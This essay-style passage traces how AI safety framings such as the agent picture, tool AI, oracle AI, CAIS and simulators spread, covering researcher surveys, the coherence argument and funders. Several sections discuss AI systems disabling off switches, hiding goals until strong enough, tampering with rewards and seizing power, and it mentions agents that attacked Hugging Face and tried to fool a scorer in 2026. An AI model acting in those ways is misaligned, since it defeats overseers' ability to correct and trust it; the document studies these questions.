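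The safety researchers surveyed may not be representative, because there were very few of them. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten out of 111. The actual number was probably smaller, because ten people choosing whole numbers can't average 2.57, whereas a group of seven fits that figure and the group's averages for all nine statements in the survey. With so few people, one person switching from strong disagreement to strong agreement would raise the average by 0.57, enough to eliminate the gap with academics. Most of the safety researchers had also attended the same fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field did the study.

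Agreement with the first statement also does not imply support for Karnofsky's tool AI. Karnofsky defined tool AI by who decides whether to act, while Field's statement is about whether AI will have goals or drives. An engineer could agree with Field's statement while building software that spends money without asking anyone. Someone who expected CAIS or thought of language models as simulators could also agree with it.

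### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suspected that much scepticism about AI risk came from not knowing the safety literature. Of the paper's respondents, 21% said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract cites the 21% in support of Field's suspicion, but mistakenly describes it as the share who "had heard of" the concept, which must have been at least 37%. Even so, this central concept of the agent picture was little known outside the safety field, and 70% of academics had at most heard of it.

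Respondents who knew instrumental convergence well were less likely to expect AI to be a tool without goals, by 29% to 41%. Reading the literature may have changed their minds, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read it. Field partly tested this by having each respondent read one of four short passages, such as Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the statements again. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between passages were too small to show that any had an effect. The result doesn't support the idea that sceptics need only hear the argument, though a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

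People who know the arguments well also disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and their premises. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values.

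Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, plays down the danger of advanced AI, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They know each other's positions, agree about what AI can currently do, and consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, for example because everyone will have an AI assistant that filters out attempts at manipulation. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks that keeping them safe forever would require software that never has a bug.

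Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests said in public, which may not reflect why they hold their views, and the guests were not a representative sample of researchers. Still, their finding fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which attributes the wide range of expert opinion on loss of control to disagreements about what future AI will be capable of, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. The framings' forecasts differ mostly on these subjects.

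### What researchers worried about by 2026

The largest of these surveys found little interest in the agent picture among AI researchers in general. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 4,260 responses in the summer of 2024 from people who had recently written papers on AI. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the open-ended answers into categories. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for incorrect or inappropriate use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for the effect on jobs.

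O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers do suggest that most think first about what people will do with AI. But the survey asked for one main worry, so it can't show how many researchers have others. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of human extinction might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. So only 3% could put existential risk first in this survey even though 77% of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

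In a later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. For each risk, the specialists gave one estimate assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and another assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds the specialists saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons.

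| Risk | As usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | 17% | 7% |

Assuming no new precautions, the specialists rated the fourth risk, which is the core of the agent picture, and the fifth, a typical concern of the ecosystem view, about equally. This resembles the 2020 result, but a catastrophe here could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, far short of human extinction. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-copying, whether the harm comes from criminals or from an AI with the wrong goals, so the top row probably includes some support for the agent picture.

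The specialists gave these estimates only for risks they said they knew about, so different groups rated competitive races and misaligned goals. People may also choose to study the risks that frighten them most. When Saeri and colleagues let everyone choose three main concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27% and concentration of power second with 24%. AI pursuing its own goals was not in the top five.

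People who lead work on existential risk had moved in a similar direction. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security answered questions about where the field should put more effort. Forty-three wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. Karnofsky had expected a similar danger from a tool's owner. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that the agent picture describes.

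The respondents may still have believed that misaligned AI was a serious danger. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and someone who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger may think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere if most of the field's money already goes to that problem. The lean toward other work came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner tended to want more work on misaligned AI. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that prominent members of the community had promoted work on human takeover in widely read memos before the meeting. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

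## Did the framings that spread have clearer arguments?

Safety researchers may have kept writing about agents because the agent framing was clearer than the alternatives. To use a framing, a researcher needs a definition that settles hard cases, an account of how harm would happen, a claim that could turn out to be false, and a problem to start working on.

| Framing | Does its definition settle hard cases? | How would harm come about? | What claim could prove false? | What could a researcher start on? |
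|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picture | No. A utility function is exact, but someone can write one for any behaviour | An agent with the wrong goal seeks power | Powerful AI will come from rapid self-improvement | Design an agent that lets people switch it off |
| Tool AI | Only for simple programs. People may stop checking the advice | Someone misuses the tool or follows bad advice | The first powerful systems will only advise | Explain a plan's consequences to its user |
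| Oracle AI | Mostly. The system only answers questions | Answers manipulate their readers | A given reward scheme removes the incentive to manipulate | Design such a scheme |
| CAIS | No. "Service" covers both image classifiers and strategic planners | People misuse services or join them into an agent | Superintelligent services will arrive before AGI agents | Study systems made of bounded parts |
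| Simulators | Partly. The line blurs once developers train a model to play one character | The model imitates a dangerous character | A model's apparent goals change with its character | Find out what determines the character |
| Ecosystem view | No. Almost every disaster has incentives behind it | Competition leads people to give up control | Firms and states will fail to agree on limits | Unclear at first; later, study collusion between agents |

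The agent picture is not especially well defined or easy to test. Critics say the work of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu will destroy the world, but the three complained (2025) that the AI safety community had no standard argument for them to answer. They treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one, and objected that it offered parables and analogies instead of the evidence they had expected.

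### A formula to work with

The agent picture's advantage, shown in the last column, was that researchers could use the expected utility formula to write a problem down, try a solution and see where it failed.

Omohundro's chess robot, for example, expects 900 wins if it leaves its off switch alone and 990 if it disables the switch. A researcher might try to fix this with utility indifference, crediting the robot with 1,000 wins whenever its owner switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 1,000, which is more than 990. But if the researcher sets the credit at 1,200, the robot scores higher switched off than playing, so it has a reason to switch itself off. Even with the credit at 1,000, it has no reason to repair a switch that breaks.

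Another problem of this kind is wireheading, in which a machine rewrites its own scoring rule so that anything it does earns the maximum score. Daniel Dewey proposed that the machine judge any change by the rule it has before the change. A robot rewarded for winning at chess would reject a rule that rewarded it for doing nothing, because it wouldn't win any games under the new rule.

This work didn't require building a powerful AI. Tool AI also raised the hard problem of explaining a plan to the person who had to approve it. But no comparable formula existed for what a person understands, so it was much less obvious how to begin.

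### The coherence argument

Researchers also had a general argument that the formula would fit any sufficiently advanced AI. Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles was an early version, and Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written in 2017, develops it at length. Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and is about to receive a slice of mushroom:

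1. A waiter offers pineapple instead for a penny. The diner prefers pineapple and pays.
2. The waiter offers onion instead of pineapple, free. The diner accepts.
3. The waiter offers mushroom instead of onion, also free. The diner accepts again.

The diner is back to a mushroom slice and has lost a penny. The waiter could repeat the offers and keep collecting pennies, so philosophers call this a money pump.

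An agent without circular preferences can rank its options, but a utility function also needs numbers. Yudkowsky derived them from a similar example, in which Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange and then accepted two or three, so she had no consistent exchange rate. An agent that never loses out in this way must trade at consistent rates, as if it had assigned a number to everything it wanted. Related arguments extend this to gambles, where the agent multiplies the numbers by probabilities.

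The remaining premise is that a capable AI system, or its developers, would notice such losses and correct whatever caused them. Yudkowsky allowed that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he claimed only that strong optimisation would remove any inconsistency simple enough for people to predict. The system would then at least look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. If utility maximisers seize resources and resist being switched off, people should expect advanced AI to do the same.

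### The robot that only twitches

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, from late 2018, disputes that last step. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action. For any agent at all, someone can define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches scores 1 at every moment. Over 100 moments it scores 100, the highest possible score. It therefore maximises utility, but it has no use for extra computers and doesn't defend its off switch.

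The coherence argument uses "utility maximiser" in two senses. In the broad sense, every possible system is one, so calling a system one doesn't help predict what it will do. Shah called this "a vacuous constraint". In the narrow sense, a utility maximiser pursues results in the world, such as winning chess games. Such a system may well be dangerous, but avoiding money pumps doesn't show that an AI is one. The pizza example works only if the diner cares about the slice, because someone who enjoyed swapping slices would have got three swaps they wanted for a penny.

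Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot. He left open whether people would build agents with goals because such agents are useful, so he was not arguing that AI would be harmless. But the claim that people would build them is about developers, and nobody can prove it from axioms.

Another gap in the mathematics is that the best-known theorem on the subject, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, takes completeness as an axiom, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima, and still has none when the Oslo job comes with a £100 bonus. No utility function over the jobs can represent this, because the Lima job would have to be worth the same as the Oslo job both with and without the bonus.

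The agent might swap Oslo with the bonus for Lima, then Lima for Oslo without the bonus, and lose £100. But it can avoid this loss without changing its preferences if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent can therefore be safe from money pumps without having the consistent numerical values that the coherence argument predicts.

### From proof to pressure

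*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, posted in December 2019, accepted Shah's logic but argued that it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) described such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggesting that coherence makes goals more likely but not certain.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes they can't attend. If the program really prefers better memberships and lower prices, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. The revised program will probably make better purchases. It is unlikely to want this exact series of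 purchases for its own sake, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that favours it.

Grace claimed only that this pressure exists. It may be weak, since humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. It also doesn't obviously affect a system without preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

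A stronger reply is that the twitching robot is a poor guide to systems trained by rewarding results. Developers often train this way, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. A system that goes round in circles gets fewer results, so training removes the habit, even if someone could invent a utility function that the habit maximizes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were clearly trying to bring about a result.

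Accepting this reply also means accepting Shah's main point, because the reply depends on how people train AI as well as on the mathematics of choice. The reply is weaker against Scientist AI, whose designers forbid rewarding the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

Philosophers have since stated the conclusion more cautiously. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that advanced AI is likely to seek power in dangerous ways "under certain assumptions". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathize with the objection that an AI might want some power, but not badly enough to destroy humanity for it. A state can seek power without wiping out all its rivals, perhaps because it cares a little about the people in them.

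### The reasons change

Some researchers noticed that the case for worrying about AI no longer rested on the same premises. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: the danger came from misaligned goals, AI abilities would jump suddenly, and catastrophe was therefore likely.

The argument depended on the sudden jump. Without it, the leading AI would have rivals almost as capable, people could learn from smaller failures, and developers would probably catch weaker systems trying to deceive them. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but kept the misaligned goals. Others dropped the misaligned goals too, and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's and rarely described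 harms on the scale of an existential catastrophe.

If progress is gradual, people might fix misaligned systems while they are weak. One commenter on Adamczewski's work answered that an early flaw could be obvious and still hard to fix, and that people might keep using the system because it was "aligned enough". Another doubted that so many people had changed their minds, saying that some had surely feared misuse in 2010 but were outside the community then.

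Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) came out of a conference where people who agreed that AI safety mattered turned out to have very different reasons. Ngo counted six arguments:

- An agent that maximises almost any goal will seize control.
- Even if people knew exactly which goal they wanted, they wouldn't know how to give it to an agent.
- Competition will put AI systems in charge of the economy, and people will become unable to correct them.
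- No known person or institution would reliably use so much power well over very long periods.
- People could do catastrophic harm with AI that does exactly what they ask.
- AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to influence how, even without knowing what would go wrong.

Ngo took the number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may have settled on the conclusion first and then looked for reasons to support it. But Ngo also gave a counterexample. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have feared deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political instability. They might have disagreed about which mattered most and still been right to worry.

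Whether six arguments are better than one depends on which assumptions they share. If each has a 10% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If all six need the same premise, which has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound can't be more than 10%. Ngo complained that nobody had made clear which assumptions the arguments shared.

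Ngo later came to see several of the six as parts of one "second species" argument. The argument is that people control much of the world because of their intelligence, so machines that are much more intelligent will probably end up in control unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. He developed this argument in a report, which he discussed with Filan (2022) in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*.

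### Ben Garfinkel's review

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, agreed least with the most detailed arguments, while those he found more plausible often amounted to a few blog posts. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) pointed out in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that millions of dollars and many career changes already depended on the arguments. Few sceptical experts had gone through them point by point.

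Garfinkel objected, among other things, to predicting what AI will do from what most possible minds would do. If each of a plane's 100 windows can be open or shut, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements has them all shut. Planes still fly with their windows shut because engineers aim for that arrangement. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead an agent to seize power, that wouldn't by itself make developers likely to build such an agent. The likelihood depends on how well the development process finds safe goals.

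Garfinkel thought it would do fairly well, because developers can't make a system useful without teaching it something about what people want. A cleaning robot whose only goal was to remove dust would wreck the house, so nobody would sell it. Developers therefore have to improve a system's goals along with its abilities. He recognised that this might not be enough for a task such as planning a city. A system could seem to share a human planner's goals, and the city might be harmed before anyone noticed the difference.

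Defenders could answer that training may produce goals that a clever system would hide until it was strong enough to act on them. Garfinkel replied that weaker systems would probably try this first and sometimes fail. If 50 systems each had an independent 90% chance of hiding a deception, the probability that all 50 would succeed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. He thought the danger was greater if progress was sudden, because developers would have fewer early failures to learn from.

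OpenAI's agents fit the first part of this forecast. They tried to fool a scorer in 2026, well before any AI could take over the world, and people found out. The second part, that developers would respond by solving the problem before building much more capable systems, is harder to check. An early warning also helps less if developers who stop would fall behind their competitors.

Garfinkel thought the arguments for AI risk were incomplete, but he still wanted the field to keep growing. He thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, partly because so few people were doing it.

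### Sound arguments and workable problems

The agent picture kept much of its research after critics found these gaps, which suggests that the soundness of its arguments wasn't the main reason for its success. Most safety researchers in the 2020 survey said they had become less worried about a single superintelligence, but many in the field went on studying agents for other reasons. The off-switch problem, for example, didn't depend on the coherence argument. An engineer who agreed with all of Shah's post could still want to know how to build an agent that lets people switch it off, because companies might build agents anyway.

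Two of the rival framings also did better once researchers had a more definite task. Drexler's report on CAIS had an unfamiliar vocabulary and no obvious first problem, whereas Dalrymple's more precise design led to a government research programme. The three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues described gave researchers something more specific to study than structural risk had. Funding and technology also changed over the same years, so these cases don't isolate the effect of a definite task, but they are what one would expect if it helped.

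Oracle AI is the main evidence against giving clear arguments too much credit for a framing's spread. The counterfactual oracle was defined more clearly than most framings, with a formula and a well-defined problem. A workable problem can attract researchers, but developers had little reason to build the oracle.

A framing seems to need less to attract discussion than to attract research. "What failure looks like" came first in LessWrong's vote with hardly any mathematics and no precise definition of the systems involved, but it had a memorable account of how things could go wrong. Tool AI also had a simple story, and people discussed it for years, even while they confused it with oracle AI. But it offered no next step to people who found it convincing.

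Clarity therefore explains part of the agent picture's success, and having problems ready to work on probably mattered more than a sound argument. But problems also become clearer because people work on them. The Singularity Institute was already employing people to think about agents when Karnofsky proposed tool AI, but he didn't set up a team to develop his idea. If someone had paid five researchers to spend five years on how to explain a machine's plan to its user, tool AI might have had its own formulas and unsolved problems too.

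## How much did institutions and funders decide?

If money and jobs decided which framing spread, the agent framing should have gained ground mainly after rich backers arrived, and a framing without backers should have stalled however good its arguments were.

### How *Superintelligence* found its readers

In its early years the Future of Humanity Institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant academic work to pay the bills. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the chapter on AI grew into a separate book. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and produced research papers. The institute circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. The institute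 hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012 to do technical safety research.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Some newspaper critics objected that existing AI was still very limited, but Bostrom had argued for starting early because the safety problem might take a long time to solve.

Bostrom had published both of his theses by 2012, before most of the institute's money arrived. The Oxford Martin School, the institute's main early funder, gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Large grants therefore can't explain why Bostrom developed the agent picture, though they may help explain how others could afford to work on it. Early on, he had a modest salary budget that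 lasted for years and colleagues who read his drafts.

### A conference and $10 million

The Future of Life Institute held its first large conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought together AI developers and experts in economics, law and ethics (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The organisers excluded the press and barred anyone from repeating a participant's remarks without permission. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015).

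An open letter then called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk, who had taken part in the conference, soon gave $10 million for such research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of it would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk's reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

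Musk gave money because experts seemed to agree, but they had signed the letter showing their agreement after a meeting paid for by a man who had worried about AI for years. Reports from the same meeting helped to persuade Karnofsky. Because both donors relied partly on that meeting, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had looked into the question separately. The letter was also worded broadly enough that a researcher who wanted AI to be robust and beneficial could sign it without expecting a machine to seek power.

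Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and in July 2015 the institute chose 37. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than the $6 million available from Musk's gift could cover. The announcement put the total at about $7 million, although the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The projects covered more than the agent picture:

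| Project | Closest framing |
|---|---|
| Simple models of an agent that lets its programmers correct its goals | Agent picture |
| Software agents that reason about whether to modify themselves | Agent picture |
| Systems that learn what people prefer by observing them (three projects) | Agent picture |
| AI that explains its decisions to people | Tool AI |
| AI that acts as its operator would have acted | Between tool and agent |
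| Keeping the economic effects of AI beneficial | Ecosystem view |
| Keeping weapons under "meaningful human control" | Tool AI, since a person decides |

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University led the project on explaining decisions, which was close to the reporting problem Yudkowsky had raised about Karnofsky's proposal. The project on imitating an operator started from something like tool AI, in which machines supply "capabilities and advice" and people decide. According to its proposal, human control of this kind would become "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improved, which is Gwern's economic argument. The project aimed to keep some of the safety of human control without asking a person about every decision.

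The amounts varied widely. A joint research centre for Oxford and Cambridge received $1.5 million and the weapons study $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. AI Impacts, which forecasts the course of AI, received $49,310, which Grace (2015) expected to help pay one part-time researcher for a year (*New funding for AI Impacts*). Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked the centre's growth directly to Bostrom's bestseller.

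Open Philanthropy said it was too early to know which lines of research would matter, and it welcomed the variety. This is evidence that the first big funders didn't impose one framing on the field. But the rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers turned down good work on the alternatives. The organisers also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the round included little work on deep learning. Mathematics about hypothetical agents needs less equipment, so small budgets may have favoured it without anyone intending it.

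### Open Philanthropy's choice in 2016

A year later, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would make AI risk a major priority. He described this as a bet of senior staff time more than money, because he wasn't sure he would find large grants to make that year. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had.

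Karnofsky focused mostly on two kinds of danger. One was misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, much like his old worry about the owner of a tool. The other was accidents, in which a goal-directed system pursues its assigned goal in harmful ways that nobody intended. His example was a system that learns from rewards, takes control of its own reward signal, and then avoids being shut down. This is a milder form of the agent picture. Karnofsky doubted such an accident was very likely, but thought it could still matter a great deal because the damage might be so large.

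Karnofsky expected to do less about harm from the widespread use of AI, such as unemployment and inequality. He thought such harm would probably be gradual, leaving time to respond, and less extreme. More people were also already working on it. A major funder was therefore focused elsewhere three years before Christiano, Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their accounts of structural and gradual harm. Kulveit and colleagues later disputed the assumption that gradual harm leaves time to respond, arguing that people lose the means of responding as the change goes on. However, Karnofsky was ranking harms such as job losses, not the loss of nearly all human influence, and he said his ranking could easily change.

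Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness (how few people work on them) and tractability (how far extra work would help). If 100 researchers studied agents and two studied AI services, another researcher would add 1% to the work on agents or 50% to the work on services. Even if agents were ten times as dangerous, the new researcher would do more good by studying services, provided extra effort helped equally with both.

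The rival framings were therefore more neglected, but the agent framing was more tractable. Karnofsky had once assumed that research done long before advanced AI would be useless by the time it arrived, but he now saw problems that people could start on at once, including how to learn a person's values and how to stop a system from tampering with its reward. The agent framing already offered problems of this kind, as the off-switch research shows, so Open Philanthropy strengthened an existing advantage.

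### Did funders follow good arguments?

Karnofsky's career counts against the view that funders promote their own ideas. He proposed tool AI and later directed the field's largest funder, but he never made tool AI its programme. By the time he had large sums to spend on AI risk, he had dropped his objection based on tool AI.

Karnofsky's case shows how much one funder's opinion could matter. Open Philanthropy deliberately gave great weight to its leaders' judgement, and Karnofsky called his change of mind a major factor in its decision to work on AI risk. If he had still believed in 2016 that tools were the likely and safer form of AI, the organisation might have funded research on how to build them.

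He defended this way of choosing by saying he had learned to take seriously the kind of "simple, logical argument with no clear flaws" that leads to a surprising conclusion and makes many people uncomfortable. He used to expect that closer inspection would reveal flaws in such arguments. After reading about the history of philanthropy, he decided that they often turned out to be valuable new ideas, and that people should take them seriously until someone found a flaw.

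If Karnofsky was right, funding followed the quality of the arguments, and institutional backing explains little by itself. But his rule is useful only if capable critics are looking for flaws. Suppose half of all such arguments are sound, and all the sound ones survive criticism. If critics are careful enough that only 10% of the unsound ones survive, a surviving argument has a 91% chance of being sound. If hardly anyone looks and 80% of the unsound ones survive, the chance is 56%. Garfinkel's review found capable critics scarce in 2020, four years after Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority.

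The rule also favours framings that are easy to explain, which has little to do with whether they are true. Someone can explain in a minute why a machine with almost any goal would try to stay switched on. Drexler needed a book-length report to explain CAIS, and the production web argument depends on how managers, banks, regulators and courts behave. Even if a complicated argument is correct, a funder will find it harder to recognise as "simple" and free of clear flaws.

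### One institute, two framings

CAIS is a better test of the effect of backing, because Drexler and Bostrom both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute was evidently not hostile to Drexler's framing, even though it contradicted the bestseller by Bostrom, the institute's director. The institute's closing statement lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* among its key papers on AI safety, alongside the oracle paper and Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence. Sandberg calls Drexler's report influential and says it anticipated many later developments.

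The two projects nevertheless had very different support. Bostrom's book had a study group, a series of conferences and newly hired researchers working on related problems. Drexler, who had joined the institute in 2011, wrote his technical report alone, and the institute had no group to turn his model into a research programme.

A shortage of money doesn't explain why Drexler's framing, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), faded. Open Philanthropy made its £13.3 million grant to the Future of Humanity Institute the year before his report appeared, and much of it remained unspent because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped hiring. People at the institute could already start their own groups and run them with wide autonomy, but CAIS had no organiser comparable to Dafoe, who later co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk. He arrived in 2017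 to set up a programme on AI governance and published a research agenda in 2018. The programme eventually became the institute's largest team.

The timing was also unlucky, because the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, a year after the CAIS report. Even a determined recruiter would then have struggled to build a team there. Sandberg, who worked at the institute and gives its side of the dispute, says that receiving one small grant took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. Lead researchers and many junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

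The closure affected the institute's projects unequally. Dafoe's programme had left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, so it kept its staff and name. Former members took work on AI safety to other organisations, and by 2024 AI companies and government agencies were studying questions that had once depended on a few people in Oxford. CAIS had no team to move. Drexler continued it in his online essays, which reached readers but created no jobs for young researchers.

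### Money for the alternatives

Some of the other framings eventually received large sums. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grant-maker. This was about twice the whole 2015 round, and it gave research on interactions between AI systems a dedicated funder four years before Hammond and colleagues published their report on multi-agent risks. Bengio's LawZero, whose design resembles an oracle, started in 2025 with nearly $30 million. ARIA funded Dalrymple's version of an open agency.

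In each case, researchers had published the main ideas before the funding came. The funders also gave to people who had an organisation to run or a programme to carry out. Karnofsky in 2012 and Drexler in 2019 had published arguments but had neither.

The donors also supported more than one framing. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute all supported the work of 2015 and later gave money to LawZero, so they were probably not protecting the agent picture from competition. A few donors could still have great influence by deciding which people and organisations to trust, whatever those people believed about agents.

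Nobody can divide the field's funding neatly by framing, because many of the biggest grants gave general support to whole organisations. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million, for example, went to an institute that employed both Bostrom and Drexler. Counting it as money for the agent picture would exaggerate the funding gap between framings, but leaving it out would omit most of the money.

### How the community passed on its ideas

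Grants were only one way for institutions to influence what people believed. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community recruits members and produces knowledge, and describes a typical path through it. A computer science student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, then finds online forums about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members post on those forums.

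Ahmed and colleagues argue in *First Monday* that the community sustains itself through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Each supports the others. For example, a forecast that advanced AI is close gives readers more reason to change careers, and those who do may write new research papers. The study helps explain why people who enter through this route tend to share assumptions that outsiders reject.

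It explains less about why one framing beat another inside the community. Shah's summary of CAIS, Christiano's failure stories and the simulator essay all appeared on such forums. If forums and career advice favoured the agent picture, it was probably because of what newcomers read first. For example, Ngo designed the curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course. He knew the alternatives well and still favoured research on agents after long discussions with Drexler, and the curriculum could pass his judgement on to many newcomers.

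The community also survived the loss of a major donor. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation, committed large sums to the community's causes, but it dissolved within the year when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. By then it evidently didn't depend on any single source of money, although Open Philanthropy and others were still giving.

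Studies of who publishes with whom support the picture of a fairly closed group, but they can't settle which framing benefited. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. They also found that 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific authors rather than from a division between the fields. The terms they used to identify safety papers included "tool AI" and "oracle AI" as well as "power-seeking", so their data group the agent picture with two of its rivals.

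*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial parts of AI safety. If a few people link universities with AI companies, the framing they choose may spread further than its number of supporters would suggest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its burdens. One of those strengths is routine criticism by people who don't share one's assumptions, which Karnofsky's rule for judging arguments requires.

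Outside this community, the agent picture never dominated research on AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, narrowed from about 2,800 results found by searching two academic databases in November 2023 and following citations from 11 influential papers. It sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify what it sees. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which included work on agents that accept correction and agents that rewrite their own code. The review left out forum posts and most papers without peer review, so it undercounts the main literature on the agent picture. Even so, it suggests that the framing succeeded most where its own institutions were strongest.

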